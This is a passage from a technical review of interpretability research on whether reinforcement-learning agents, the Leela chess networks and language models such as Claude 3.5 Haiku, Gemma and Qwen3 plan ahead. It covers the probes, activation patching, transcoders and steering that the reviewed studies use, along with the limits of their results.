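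After some experimentation, the researchers limited the concept to the next 16 moves. One version labelled the squares that the agent would visit in those moves, and another also labelled the direction of movement. A 1x1 probe could predict the visited squares fairly accurately, and a 3x3 probe was hardly better, which suggests that this information is at the matching position in memory. For the version with direction, 3x3 probes did much better than 1x1 probes. Bush and colleagues were unsure how to interpret this. The agent may spread information about direction over neighbouring positions, or it may represent only which squares it will visit, in which case a 3x3 probe could decode the direction from the shape of the path.

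The predictions mostly formed connected paths when drawn on the maze, and these paths developed from step to step as in Sokoban. The paths varied in length because they often led to a particular goal, such as a pill or a ghost that the agent could eat. The agent also seemed to consider several paths at once and to change large parts of its plan. A fixed limit of 16 moves fits such plans badly, which may explain the fairly low scores. The researchers conclude that the concepts they probed for are "mere correlates" of the ones the agent uses. They did not try any interventions.

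Finding the right concept may be the hardest part to automate as well. Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, gave AI agents a trained Sokoban agent and asked them whether it planned, while withholding the published findings. Their best system recovered 75.8 per cent of Bush and colleagues' findings and did better on probing than on interventions. The other systems recovered 6.1 to 19.2 per cent. Judging from their records, unsuitable probe targets chosen early on seem to have held back the later steps.

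### Networks without a map of the board

All the networks so far keep the layout of the board, so none of them shows what happens when spatial localization fails. There is much less evidence on that case. In *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis*, Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan (2026) studied an agent that searches for food and water in ForageWorld, a 96×96 grid of which it sees only a small part at a time. The agent uses a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network whose hidden state is a list of numbers with no spatial arrangement, so a probe for each square would have no matching position to read from. The researchers instead trained a separate recurrent network to decode the agent's future position from the whole hidden state, and could predict it with high accuracy at least 50 to 100 moves ahead.

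They regard this as a strong indicator of planning. It is evidence that some information about the future can be decoded without a map, but there are reasons for caution. An extra training objective rewarded the agent for tracking its current position, so this network may represent positions unusually clearly. A recurrent decoder can also do more computation of its own than a linear probe can. The test measured prediction but did not check whether changing the hidden state would change the route. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that their approach "transfers readily" to other recurrent architectures, but give no figures there to support this.

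An informal blog report, *Do Model-free RL Agents Represent Each Other's Intent?*, describes a more instructive failure. The attempt began with two agents in a 9×7 gridworld with three corridors. Each agent knew its own destination and had to infer its partner's. The agents used a modified DRC(3,3) that kept the grid layout, and a probe tried to decode which corridor the partner would take. The probe's F1 was at chance at the start of the episode and reached 0.903 by the fifth step. Strictly speaking, this is information about another agent's plan. Some of it may also come from seeing the partner's position, which could give away its corridor by the fifth step, and the report mentions no comparison with a probe on the raw board.

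Adding the probe's vector to the hidden state slightly changed the probabilities of the agent's next action, but the agent kept to its route. Only one of the three corridor vectors had a larger effect than a random vector. The report's explanation is that the direction that best predicts the partner's corridor probably differs from the one the agent uses to choose its moves.

The next test used Overcooked, a game in which agents cook and serve soup together. The available pre-trained agents had an encoder that compressed the 5×5 board into 64 numbers before passing them to a recurrent layer, a GRU. Adding a vector for "dish" lowered the team's score by 20 points. But there was no way to specify which dish, where it was or who was holding it, so the drop was hard to interpret. This was one informal attempt, and a different probe might have worked.

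### Reusing, refitting and reproducing

| Case | Sense of transfer supported | Evidence and limits |
|---|---|---|
| Four new DRC(3,3) runs | refitting and reproducing | same kinds of channels and kernels; no interventions |
| Larger boards | reusing, but within one network | path values fade with distance |
| DRC(1,1) | refitting; reproducing in part | decoding and behaviour; weaker long-range plans |
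| DRC(1,9) | refitting and reproducing | decoding and interventions |
| DRC(9,1) | refitting and reproducing | later layers; vectors four times as strong |
| Multi-expert ConvLSTMs | refitting; reproducing in part | agent movements only; no interventions |
| 24-block ResNet | refitting and reproducing | interventions work best far from the most readable layers |
| 9-block ResNet | refitting; reproducing in part | decoding only; best with all layers together |
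| Mini PacMan | refitting, with a new concept | path-like plans; no interventions |
| ForageWorld | a similar finding with a different tool | decoding only |
| Corridor gridworld | refitting of the probe only | intervention left the route unchanged |
| Overcooked | none | no board positions to probe |

None of these studies took a probe fitted on one network and applied it unchanged to another. This would probably fail even between two DRC(3,3) agents, because their channels are in different orders.

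Refitting worked on every Sokoban network in the table, with and without recurrence. The researchers kept the two concepts and still used a small probe for each square, but they had to choose the layer again, and sometimes the probe size or vector strength. The evidence that the agent forms a plan and acts on it is narrower. Outside DRC(3,3), it comes from three agents, DRC(1,9), DRC(9,1) and the 24-block ResNet, and Bush and colleagues call these results preliminary. All three agents play Sokoban and keep its board layout in their activations.

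## How was look-ahead found in a chess network, and how far does the method reach?

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine modelled on AlphaZero. It combines an explicit tree search, which people can read directly, with a neural network, which researchers have to decode. The network is a transformer, but its internal state is laid out like the board, as in the Sokoban networks.

### The tree and the network inside it

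Before each move, Leela's search builds a tree of possible continuations. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, describe what the tree stores for every move *a* in a position *s*. It holds a prior *P*(*s*, *a*) from the network, the number of visits *N*(*s*, *a*), and the average value *Q*(*s*, *a*) of the positions reached through that move. At each position, the search follows the move with the highest

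*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *c* · *P*(*s*, *a*) · √(Σ *N*(*s*, *b*)) / (1 + *N*(*s*, *a*)),

where the sum runs over all moves *b* in the position and *c* sets how much weight the second term gets. The first term favours moves that have led to good positions so far, and the second favours moves that the network recommends but the search has rarely tried. When the search stops, the engine plays the most visited move. Anyone who logs the tree can follow the most visited moves to see the line the engine expects, and can also see which alternatives it examined and how it rated them.

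The policy network, which supplies the priors, leaves no such record. It assigns a probability to every legal move in a position in a single pass. In the AXRP podcast interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), the researcher Erik Jenner contrasts this with playing from a big explicit search tree. The policy network is strong even without search, with a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. Its training target came from earlier searches, so it had to learn to produce the results of a search in one pass. It might do this by looking ahead internally or by recognising patterns.

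MuZero's search tree is only partly readable. It records moves, visits and values, but its positions are hidden states that a learned network computes from one another. Standard training teaches MuZero to predict good moves, values and rewards from these states, so they need not correspond to real board positions. Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, trained MuZero together with a decoder that turns hidden states back into boards or screens. In 9×9 Go and the board game Gomoku, the decoded boards were accurate for a few imagined moves but had blurred by 20. The decoded screens were worse in three Atari games, especially for small moving objects. MuZero still played well, apparently because its search corrected many of the errors. Since the decoder was part of the training, these hidden states may be easier to decode than those of an ordinary MuZero.

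The first interpretability work on chess networks looked for concepts instead of plans. McGrath and colleagues (2022) trained linear probes on AlphaZero's activations and found concepts that human players use. Schut and colleagues (2025) later extracted concepts that seemed to be AlphaZero's own and taught some of them to people. Neither study specifically tested whether the network looks ahead.

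### A future move with an address

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) were the first to demonstrate look-ahead, in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They studied a Leela policy network with 15 layers and about 109 million parameters. The network has one token for each of the 64 squares. It computes a move's score from the final activations at two squares, the one the piece leaves and the one it lands on (the target square). Jenner and colleagues guessed that the network also represents *future* moves at their own squares, in which case researchers would know where to look for each one.

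In one of the puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White then gives checkmate by moving a rook to h4. The rook move is the third, counting both sides' moves. If the network looks ahead, its activations at h4 should influence whether it plays the knight to g6.

The researchers started from 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move and a best line at least three moves long. They discarded every puzzle that a smaller, weaker Leela network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. They also discarded puzzles the main network failed, since they had no reason to expect it to represent the right line. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

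For activation patching, the researchers needed a second version of each board that differed in one detail, such as a missing piece. They generated many random changes and kept those that greatly affected the main network's choice of move but hardly affected a weaker network's. They then patched the activations for one square in one layer at a time and measured how much the log odds of the correct move, log(*p* / (1 − *p*)), fell.

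The altered square mattered most in early layers, and the target of the first move mattered most in late layers. In the layers between, the target of the third move became unusually important. Patching it in layer 10 lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a move's probability from 50 per cent to 13 per cent. The most influential of the other 61 squares had an average effect of only 0.55.

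The researchers patched individual attention heads and found that one, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), often carries information from the third move's target square to the first move's target square. In the example, these are h4 and g6. The head has 4,096 attention weights, one for each pair of squares. Setting only that pair's weight to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of puzzles, a much larger effect than removing the other 4,095 together.

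Other heads follow the way a particular piece moves. In "rook heads", for example, each square attends to squares a rook's move away. The researchers blocked information leaving the target square of the third move, in the heads for the piece that would move there. This should hide the consequences of that move. In 60 per cent of the puzzles with longer lines, the log odds of the correct move fell by at least 1.5. Doing the same in the heads for other pieces had little effect.

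Finally, they built a probe with the same form as L12H12's attention score. Given the first move's target square *t*, it scores every square *y* as a possible target for the third move:

score(*y*) = (*U h*ᵧ) · (*V h*ₜ) + *b*

Here *h*ᵧ and *h*ₜ are the activations at the two squares, and *U*, *V* and *b* are learned. The probe found the right square 92 per cent of the time after layer 12. The same kind of probe on a randomly initialised network reached 15 per cent, well above the 1.6 per cent expected from guessing among 64 squares, so a probe can sometimes find the square even when the network has not learned to look ahead. The 92 per cent figure comes only from hard puzzles that the network solves, so it is weak evidence about ordinary positions.

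### Look-ahead or long patterns?

*Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that these results fit a simpler explanation, in which the network has memorised patterns that span several moves and has no general procedure for working moves out. The post reports a test of Leela on 1,895 composed chess problems with one winning move, which are unlike most positions from real games. Leela found the first move in slightly more than half. If it calculated the way people do, longer mates should be harder, but it solved them more often than short ones. Its estimated chance of winning was about 40 per cent for the mates it solved and 30 per cent for those it missed, though all of them were wins.

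A co-author of the paper replied in the comments that these problems may be so hard that Leela often finds the first move by luck, which the filter with the weaker network was meant to prevent. The co-author also accepted that look-ahead may account for only a small part of Leela's strength.

A memorised pattern that includes the rook's later move to h4 would still be a plan in the broad sense. It would meet Bush and colleagues' stricter definition only if the network also evaluated the line. A plan built from memorised patterns is more likely to be missing in unusual positions, so the difference affects how far a tool can be trusted.

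### How far ahead, and in which positions?

*Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) applied the same tools to the same network and extended them to the fifth and seventh moves. The seventh move is the player's own fourth, three turns after the current one. Patching the fifth move's target square had a clear effect in many puzzles. For the seventh move, the effect was small and the probe did only slightly better than one trained on a random network, so seven moves is probably close to the limit.

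Cruz also sorted the puzzles by which moves land on the same square. The code 112 means that the first two moves land on the same square and the third lands on a different one.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the third move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | the opponent captures the piece that just moved, then the player moves elsewhere | strongest; L12H12 is the most important head |
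| 123 | all three moves land on different squares | weaker; no single head stands out |
| 122 | the player captures the piece that the opponent just moved | weakest; no single head stands out |

L12H12 is therefore partly specialised for sacrifices. This affects the original result too, because the first two moves share a target in 83 per cent of Jenner and colleagues' filtered puzzles, compared with 47 per cent before filtering. L12H12 also matters more when the line ends in checkmate, while another head, L12H17, matters more in some longer lines that don't end in checkmate. A tool that monitored only L12H12 would miss much of the look-ahead in other kinds of position.

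Probing and patching also gave different results for the opponent's moves. Cruz's probes decoded the opponent's replies quite well, but patching the target squares of those replies had little direct effect. The network may use this information in a way that patching one square at a time doesn't detect.

To test whether the network represents more than one line, Cruz found about 600 puzzles in which it did not clearly favor either of two first moves. Patching the third-move square of one line often made the other line's first move more likely. This would be expected if the network compares the two lines, though the groups of puzzles were small (36 to 111 in the reported cases). Cruz does not claim to have settled whether this is real planning or sophisticated pattern matching.

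### When the network does not play the move it has found

Sandmann and colleagues found many positions where a researcher can read a winning line from the network's activations, but the network doesn't play the first move of that line.

A later study examined the Leela network that Jenner and colleagues had studied, using a version of the logit lens, which shows what a network would output if its remaining layers contributed nothing. In some puzzles, the correct move was the top choice at an intermediate layer but not in the final output. The study selected hard puzzles in the same way as the original and found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

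Look-ahead seemed to work in the forgotten puzzles. Patching showed the same sequence of important squares, and cutting the single L12H12 connection again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10 per cent of cases. Probes decoded the third move with up to 79 per cent accuracy, compared with 90 per cent in solved puzzles.

The forgotten puzzles differed in the late layers, where the network usually replaced the winning move with a quiet one. In these puzzles, 87.3 per cent of the winning lines involved a sacrifice, and Sandmann and colleagues attribute the network's preference for quiet moves to learned priors for safe play, which are sensible in most games. When they steered the network to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7 per cent of these puzzles.

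That figure probably overstates how often the network fails because a safety prior overrides a solution. Puzzles reward aggressive play, so a general push towards aggression should help with them anyway. In a broader puzzle set, the same steering led the network to solve 62.4 per cent of the forgotten puzzles, but also 34.4 per cent of those it had not solved at any layer. With steering, the network solved 519 new puzzles but failed 129 that it had previously solved.

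In 63.4 per cent of forgotten puzzles, the correct move was still the top choice after the last attention step, and the perceptron in the final layer then overrode it. A plan read before that point could therefore be accurate and still give the wrong prediction. Predicting the move also requires estimating what competes with the plan and checking that the planned move is still preferred at the output. The full engine can often recover the forgotten move by searching, and in those cases its search tree is a better guide to what it will play.

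In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) describe a similar example in BT4, a newer Leela network. In one position, BT4 gives an immediate checkmate a probability of only 28.8 per cent. When they removed the feature that detects White's own pawn on g2, the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. The pawn has no part in the checkmate, and they conclude that BT4 overvalues defence in this position.

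### Other chess networks

Lin and colleagues provide the best evidence of look-ahead in a second Leela network, BT4. They replaced its perceptrons with transcoders and its attention layers with a sparse equivalent, then measured how removing each feature changed the probability of a chosen move. In the knight sacrifice that Jenner and colleagues used as their example, features for a rook attack were active at h4, and a later attention feature carried this information to g6.

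This reproduces the finding in one position, with a different tool. BT4 has more attention heads per layer and longer activation vectors, so neither the label L12H12 nor the old probe's weights would carry over, but square addresses such as h4 do because they are still tokens in BT4. Sandmann and colleagues also found forgotten puzzles in four other Leela networks, but ran their look-ahead and steering tests on only one.

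Researchers have also trained a similar transformer to play from the evaluations of Stockfish, a conventional chess engine. Jenner and colleagues suggest that it may look ahead too, but neither they nor Cruz nor Sandmann and colleagues tested it. If a network of this kind still has a token for each square, patching could work much as before. But if it outputs an evaluation instead of a probability for each move, researchers would need to measure how patching changes a move's evaluation. They would also need to find where the network collects the information for its answer, since that might no longer be the first move's target square.

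The method would need larger changes to work on a model trained on text move lists. Its tokens are pieces of game notation, so no token represents the square h4, and it is not obvious where to look for a future move. Karvonen (2024) found that such a model can keep track of the current board, so researchers could start by probing the whole activation vector at the latest token for the third move. Patching would be harder to set up because they could not simply delete a piece from the input. They would need two legal games that lead to almost the same position. There appears to be no published test of look-ahead in this kind of model.

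## What did feature-based tools find when they moved from Claude to open language models?

Researchers can guess where to look for a future move in a chess network because every square has a token, but a language model has no corresponding position for a future word. Several groups have therefore started by using a sparse autoencoder or transcoder to look for active features related to a word the model has not yet written. The most influential result of this kind comes from one of Anthropic's Claude models, and attempts to find the same thing in open models have mostly given weaker or negative results.

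### The rhyme in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". To find out where "rabbit" came from, they used a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Each of its features helps predict the outputs of its own layer and all later ones, whereas a feature in a per-layer transcoder helps predict the output of only one layer.

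The researchers found that an important group of features was active at the line break, before the second line began. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for "rabbit" and "habit", and these later promoted the final word. The researchers had expected improvisation, with features for sound and meaning combining at the end of the line to produce "rabbit".

When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features and let the model write the line again, it wrote a different line that led naturally to "habit". The "rabbit" features also helped produce the word "like" by activating features for comparisons. In another experiment, the researchers suppressed both candidate words and added a "green" feature from another poem, at one token position at a time. The final word changed only when they did this at the line break. In Hanna and Ameisen's terms, the model planned both forward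 and backward.

This full analysis covers one poem. In a broader test, Lindsey and colleagues injected "rabbit" or "green" features into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases, though one of the successes they print ends in "hare". In the printed examples, the new word usually doesn't rhyme with the first line ("green" follows "light"), so the test measures control over the last word more than the choice of a rhyme.

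The researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. Either the transcoder lacked the right features for the other poems, or the model doesn't always plan. They say their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of all the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are cases where it worked.

Outside researchers cannot repeat the experiment, because Anthropic has not released the model's weights or the transcoder. They can no longer collect new poems through Anthropic's programming interface either, because the company retired the model on 19 February 2026, according to its *Model deprecations*. They can, however, adapt the method to open models. In a joint post from August 2025, Lindsey, Nanda, McGrath and researchers from several organisations reported that such work had reproduced many of the original findings, though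 the behaviours in small models were often less "exciting".

### Two tests for a planned token

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani, Watts and colleagues, 2025) turned the idea behind the Claude result into a procedure that could be run on many prompts. It applied the procedure to Gemma-2-2B, an open Google model with about two billion parameters, using sparse autoencoders Google had already released.

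Suppose the model is about to write token *y*ₙ and will later write token *y*ₘ. Nainani and colleagues count a feature at an earlier position as a planning feature for *y*ₘ if it passes two tests.

- *Future-token encoding.* When a feature is active, it adds a particular direction *W* to the reconstructed activations. Multiplying *W* by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The future token *y*ₘ must be among the highest-scoring tokens (the top ten in their examples).
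- *Precursor influence.* The researchers subtract this direction from the residual stream *h* at the feature's layer and position, giving *h* − α*W*, and let the model continue. The next token *y*ₙ has to change, at least one token between *y*ₙ and *y*ₘ has to change, and *y*ₘ has to disappear from the output.

Gemma-2-2B has 26 layers, and each autoencoder has about 16,000 features. For a prompt of 100 tokens, testing every feature at every position would take 26 × 16,000 × 100 tests, or about 4.2 × 10⁷. (The paper prints 4.2 × 10⁶, a tenth of the correct number.) The researchers therefore narrow the search in stages.

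1. They find a small set of features that accounts for the next token. With all other features set to zero, this set must recover at least 60 per cent of the model's original prediction. This leaves 20,000 to 30,000 combinations of feature, layer and position. The paper calls this a 150-fold reduction, but with the corrected total it is between 1,400- and 2,100-fold.
2. They keep the features that pass the future-token test, and group those that point to the same future token from the same layer and position. A group has about 50 members on average.
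3. They test each group for precursor influence, using several values of α.
4. Within the groups that pass, they work backwards to find the earliest point at which the model was planning for the token.
5. They test the remaining features again just before the model writes *y*ₘ, to see whether any of them affect it only then.

The researchers give each feature one of four verdicts. "Planning" means it passes both tests for a token that isn't in the prompt. "Improvisation" means it encodes the future token but affects that token only just before the model writes it. "Neither" means it encodes no future token. They use "can't say" when the token already appears in the prompt, or when steering turns the output into nonsense.

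Gemma completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature passed both tests at any point in the line. The researchers inspected the roughly 26,000 features behind the word "habit". Some responded to sounds such as "et" and others to compulsion, as in "had to grab". The features that promoted "habit" itself mattered only at the final step. Lindsey and colleagues had expected to find this kind of improvisation in Claude.

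### Sorting a list of tuples

Nainani and colleagues also ran the procedure on 60 short Python exercises that the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-2B solves correctly. In one, the model has to sort pairs such as `('English', 88)` by the second element, the mark. It has written `sorted(marks` and is about to continue with `, key=lambda x: x[1])`, where `x[1]` is the mark because Python counts from zero.

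The next token *y*ₙ is the comma, and the future token *y*ₘ is the "1", eight tokens later. At the word `sorted`, in the first layer, the researchers found a feature whose direction gives "1" the highest score of any token, so it passes the future-token test. The model cannot be copying the "1", because it doesn't appear in the prompt. When the researchers subtracted the direction with a strength of 80, the model wrote a closing bracket instead of the comma and ended the function without writing "1". This case therefore counts as planning. The shortened program sorts by subject name and fails the exercise.

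Meeting all three conditions is weaker evidence than it might seem. Once the closing bracket replaces the comma, the function call is complete, so the other two changes follow almost automatically. A feature that encouraged any sorting rule, without specifying the second element, could have passed the precursor test in the same way. The link to "1" in particular comes mainly from the direction's scores. Replacing the feature with one for "0" and getting `x[0]` would be better evidence, and closer to what Lindsey and colleagues did with "rabbit" and "green".

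The procedure labelled 24 of the 60 exercises, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. Gemma sometimes switched between the two even from one token to the next, and the researchers found no clear rule for when it switched. The version without instruction tuning solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. This version often showed planning features too, sometimes for the wrong token. In an exercise on tetrahedral numbers, it had features for both the correct "2" and an incorrect minus sign, and suppressing the minus-sign features led it to the correct formula.

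Nainani and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning refines a model's existing ability to plan rather than creating it. This is plausible, but they selected exercises that the tuned model could solve, and the planning exercises may simply have been harder.

### Articles and measure words in Qwen3

Hanna and Ameisen set a higher standard for backward planning than Nainani and colleagues do, because they require the representation of the planned word to cause the model to write a context that suits that word. In their precursor test, Nainani and colleagues count any change to the intermediate tokens, even if the original tokens had not prepared for the future one.

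Hanna and Ameisen built feature circuits for five Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, using per-layer transcoders with 163,840 features each. Their main test used 458 descriptions of professions and objects, 105 of which required "an". All the models did well on "a", so the informative measure is recall on "an", the share of those 105 cases in which the model wrote "an".

| Qwen3 size | Recall on "an" | Active planning features in these cases |
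|---|---|---|
| 0.6B and 1.7B | zero (always "a") | very few |
| 4B and 8B | intermediate, rising with size | many when correct, far fewer when wrong |
| 14B | above 0.8 | many, whether correct or wrong |

The smaller models often represent the noun internally but still produce the wrong article. The problem is clearer in a similar task about animals, where they compute the right number but write "there are 1 dog".

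In the 14B model's circuit for the accountant example, features for accounting activate features that promote the word "accountant", which in turn activate features that promote "an". To test whether the model uses this route, Hanna and Ameisen set the planning features to zero in examples that each model got right, which made "an" less likely. In examples that it got wrong, they multiplied the planning features by five, which made "an" much more likely, including in the 4B and 8B models. Neither change had much effect on "a", which the models tend to write anyway. Multiplying randomly chosen features did not help.

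A simpler possible explanation for these results is that the direction for "accountant" happens to resemble the output direction for "an", so the feature raises the article's score without any intermediate step. Hanna and Ameisen checked this by changing the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, which leaves only the direct effect. In this test, zeroing the features did less damage, and boosting them hurt performance as often as it helped. The planning features therefore seem to work mostly through the features that promote "an". Nainani and colleagues' procedure has no comparable check.

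The result also held for some other kinds of grammatical agreement. Chinese uses measure words between a number and a noun, like "loaf" in "one loaf of bread". In ten Chinese sentences, Hanna and Ameisen replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The measure word changed as expected in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally more often in the larger models. With the Spanish articles "el" and "la", interventions had little effect, mainly because few planning features were active. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the models learn to plan piecemeal, starting with common patterns that matter for their training.

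### Couplets in Qwen3

For the rhyming task, Hanna and Ameisen used 985 first lines generated by Qwen3-32B, so that the models could not complete the couplets from memory. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60 per cent of the time.

The model's circuit uses the rhyme at a different point from Claude's. The model shows little sign of a plan when it begins the second line. Towards the end of that line, features for "near the end of a line" become active and cause attention to retrieve the rhyme from the end of the first line. When Hanna and Ameisen turned these features up near the start of the second line, all the models except the smallest rhymed more than two tokens early.

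Hanna and Ameisen then tried to change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original rhyme features by −3 and added the features of a different rhyme at seven times their usual strength. The 8B and 14B models then ended the second line with the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. This is a fairly large effect, since these models rhyme only about 60 per cent of the time without intervention. Hanna and Ameisen count it as forward planning.

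The steered models also wrote different words before the rhyme, but these words did little to make the new rhyme more likely. Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original line and the steered line, then had the model finish each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often for both lines.

The lack of preparation may be partly because the target was a sound rather than a particular word. Many words end in "-ayed", so almost any line might lead to one, whereas a line that has to end in "rabbit" needs to bring in an animal. Hanna and Ameisen did find some features for particular words, such as one that promotes "night" before the model writes "in the night". When they added such features to the openings of simple children's stories, the 14B model sometimes wrote a suitable phrase, such as "had a recurring dream", but only about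 10 per cent of its outputs contained the promoted word, stayed coherent and adapted the context to fit.

### Cross-layer transcoders on smaller models

In *Planning or Improvisation?*, Jacopin (2026) adapted the experiment in which Lindsey and colleagues steered Claude at one position after another. Jacopin tested seven combinations of four open models, with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, and six open cross-layer transcoders. Each test suppressed features for the poem's natural rhyme and injected a feature for a different rhyme.

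In all seven combinations, the intervention worked at a single position, as in Claude, but that position was the last token before the rhyme word (in one case, the token before that). Steering at the line break had no effect on the rhyme. The injected word became a likely choice in only two combinations, with probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Random features also tended to have their largest effect at the last token. The single peak therefore shows where the next word is easiest to influence, which is not necessarily where the model chose it.

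One objection is that these prompts stopped just before the rhyme, so the model had nothing to plan. Jacopin therefore steered at the line break and had the models write the whole line. With one transcoder for Gemma 2 2B, the injected word became the first word in 703 of 720 lines, but the rhyme at the end did not change to match.

This behaviour may come from how Jacopin chose the features. Lindsey and colleagues had started from a finished line and traced its last word back to the features that caused it. No such tool was available for Jacopin's transcoders, so Jacopin searched for features whose directions promote rhyming words. Such features tend to mean "say this word now", so the search would miss a plan held in other features.

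A further test on Gemma 2 2B did not use features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that differed only in the last word before the line break, and patched the entire activation at the line break, in every layer, from one poem into the other. The new line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching, a difference small enough to be chance. This makes it unlikely that the line break alone controls the rhyme in this model. But the original rhyming word is still in the text, and later tokens can attend to it directly, as they do in Qwen3, so the model could still hold the rhyme somewhere else.

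### What the negative results can mean

| Study | Models | Dictionary of features | Test for a plan | Result on rhymes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | cross-layer transcoder, 30 million features | changing a planned word changes the line | forward and backward planning |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma-2-2B | sparse autoencoders, about 16,000 features per layer | encodes a future token and affects the tokens before it | none found in one poem |
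| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | per-layer transcoders, 163,840 features per layer | causes the later output and a suitable context | forward planning in larger models, little backward |
| Jacopin | four models, up to 2.6B | six cross-layer transcoders | steering or patching at the line break changes the rhyme | none found at the line break |

Each move from Claude to an open model changed the model, its size, the dictionary and the test at once, so a negative result could come from any of these changes.

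Gemma-2-2B may be too small to plan a rhyme. Or the autoencoders may have missed the plan. They covered only the perceptrons' outputs, and Google had trained them on the base model, while the poem came from the instruction-tuned one. The test could also miss a plan, because it requires an immediate change in the next token and a feature that directly promotes the future word. Lindsey and colleagues found planned words in only about half of their poems, so a failure on this single poem would be unsurprising even if Gemma planned as often as Claude.

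Jacopin's patching result makes it less likely that the tools missed a feature at the line break in this model. Larger Gemma models may well differ. In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) found a feature for "-ight" rhymes in Gemma 2 9B. It is active at the first line break of a couplet but not the second, where there is nothing left to rhyme. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B does not single out the rhyme at the line break. A feature's activity there would not by itself make the line break a planning site in Ma and Rui's sense.

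The negative result on Qwen3 is narrower. Steering changed the rhyme, so Hanna and Ameisen had found features that matter, but they did not find preparation for the rhyme. Their rules for identifying rhyme features missed many of them, so steering may have changed only part of the plan. Model size may also matter, since the results for the 8B and 14B models moved slightly in the direction that backward planning predicts. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so we can't tell how far the trend would have to continue.

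Even with the same model and dictionary, the choice of feature can greatly change the result. Using one transcoder on Qwen3-0.6B, Jacopin first injected a feature that raised the target word's probability by at most 3.5-fold, so a researcher who tried only that feature would have reported almost no effect. When he replaced it with a feature that more closely matched the word, the largest increase was 33,860-fold, although the probability still stayed below 1 per cent.

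Hanna and Ameisen's comparison across sizes is easier to interpret because they used the same kind of transcoder and the same tasks throughout, and kept to one model family to isolate the effect of scale. They would also like to see comparisons between families, but say the lack of transcoders for similarly capable models currently prevents this. They do not think circuits are always specific to one model. Circuits for multi-step factual questions look similar in Gemma-2-2B and Claude, despite the difference in size.

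## Why do cheaper tools disagree about which language models plan a rhyme?

Steering vectors, probes and activation patching work without a transcoder, so researchers can try them on many more models. In 2026, two groups used them to look for rhyme planning across several model families. Maar, Paperno and colleagues concluded in *What's the plan?* that implicit planning (planning in the activations, with nothing written down) is universal in language models with about one billion parameters or more. Ma and Rui concluded that only one of their 14 models causally uses rhyme information at the line break.

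Both groups had models complete rhyming couplets. The last word of the first line, called the cue word, sets the sound the model has to match. In nearly every model, changing the activation at the cue word changes the rhyme. Changing it at the line break, one or two tokens later, strongly affects the rhyme in only a few. The groups agree on these results and disagree mainly about whether influence from the cue word counts as planning.

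### Steering at one token

Maar and colleagues tried to change a rhyme by editing a single activation. They collected first lines for ten rhymes, with 85 lines per rhyme for computing steering vectors and 20 for testing. To steer from "-ing" to "-ight", they computed this vector at one layer and one token position:

*s* = *m* · (mean activation for "-ight" lines − mean activation for "-ing" lines)

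(The paper prints sums here, but its text describes averages.) They set the multiplier *m* to 1.5 because values slightly above 1 gave more consistent results. They then added *s* to the residual stream at the cue word or the line break and let the model write the second line.

In one example, the first line ended in "a bird's wing", and Gemma 2 9B continued with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When they steered it towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". The new rhyme is their evidence for forward planning. The change in the words before it suggests backward planning, but those words might have changed without making "light" any more likely. They therefore used a regeneration test:

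1. The model writes a second line, with or without steering.
2. The researchers delete the first line and the last word of the second.
3. The model fills in the missing word, with nothing to tell it that the line belongs to a couplet.
4. The researchers count how often the word has the intended rhyme.

For instance, if the model often follows "And stood for years, enduring every" with "trick", the line itself sets up an "-ick" rhyme. For comparison, the researchers measured how often the model produced each of the other rhymes there.

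They ran these tests on 23 models from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. For each model and pair of rhymes, they used the layer and position where steering worked best. The steered models usually produced the new rhyme about as often as they rhymed correctly without steering. Only the weakest rhymers, the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, fell well short. In the regeneration test, every model beat chance without steering, and the steered lines led to their new rhyme about as often as the unsteered lines led to the original one. Larger models and instruction-tuned models generally scored higher.

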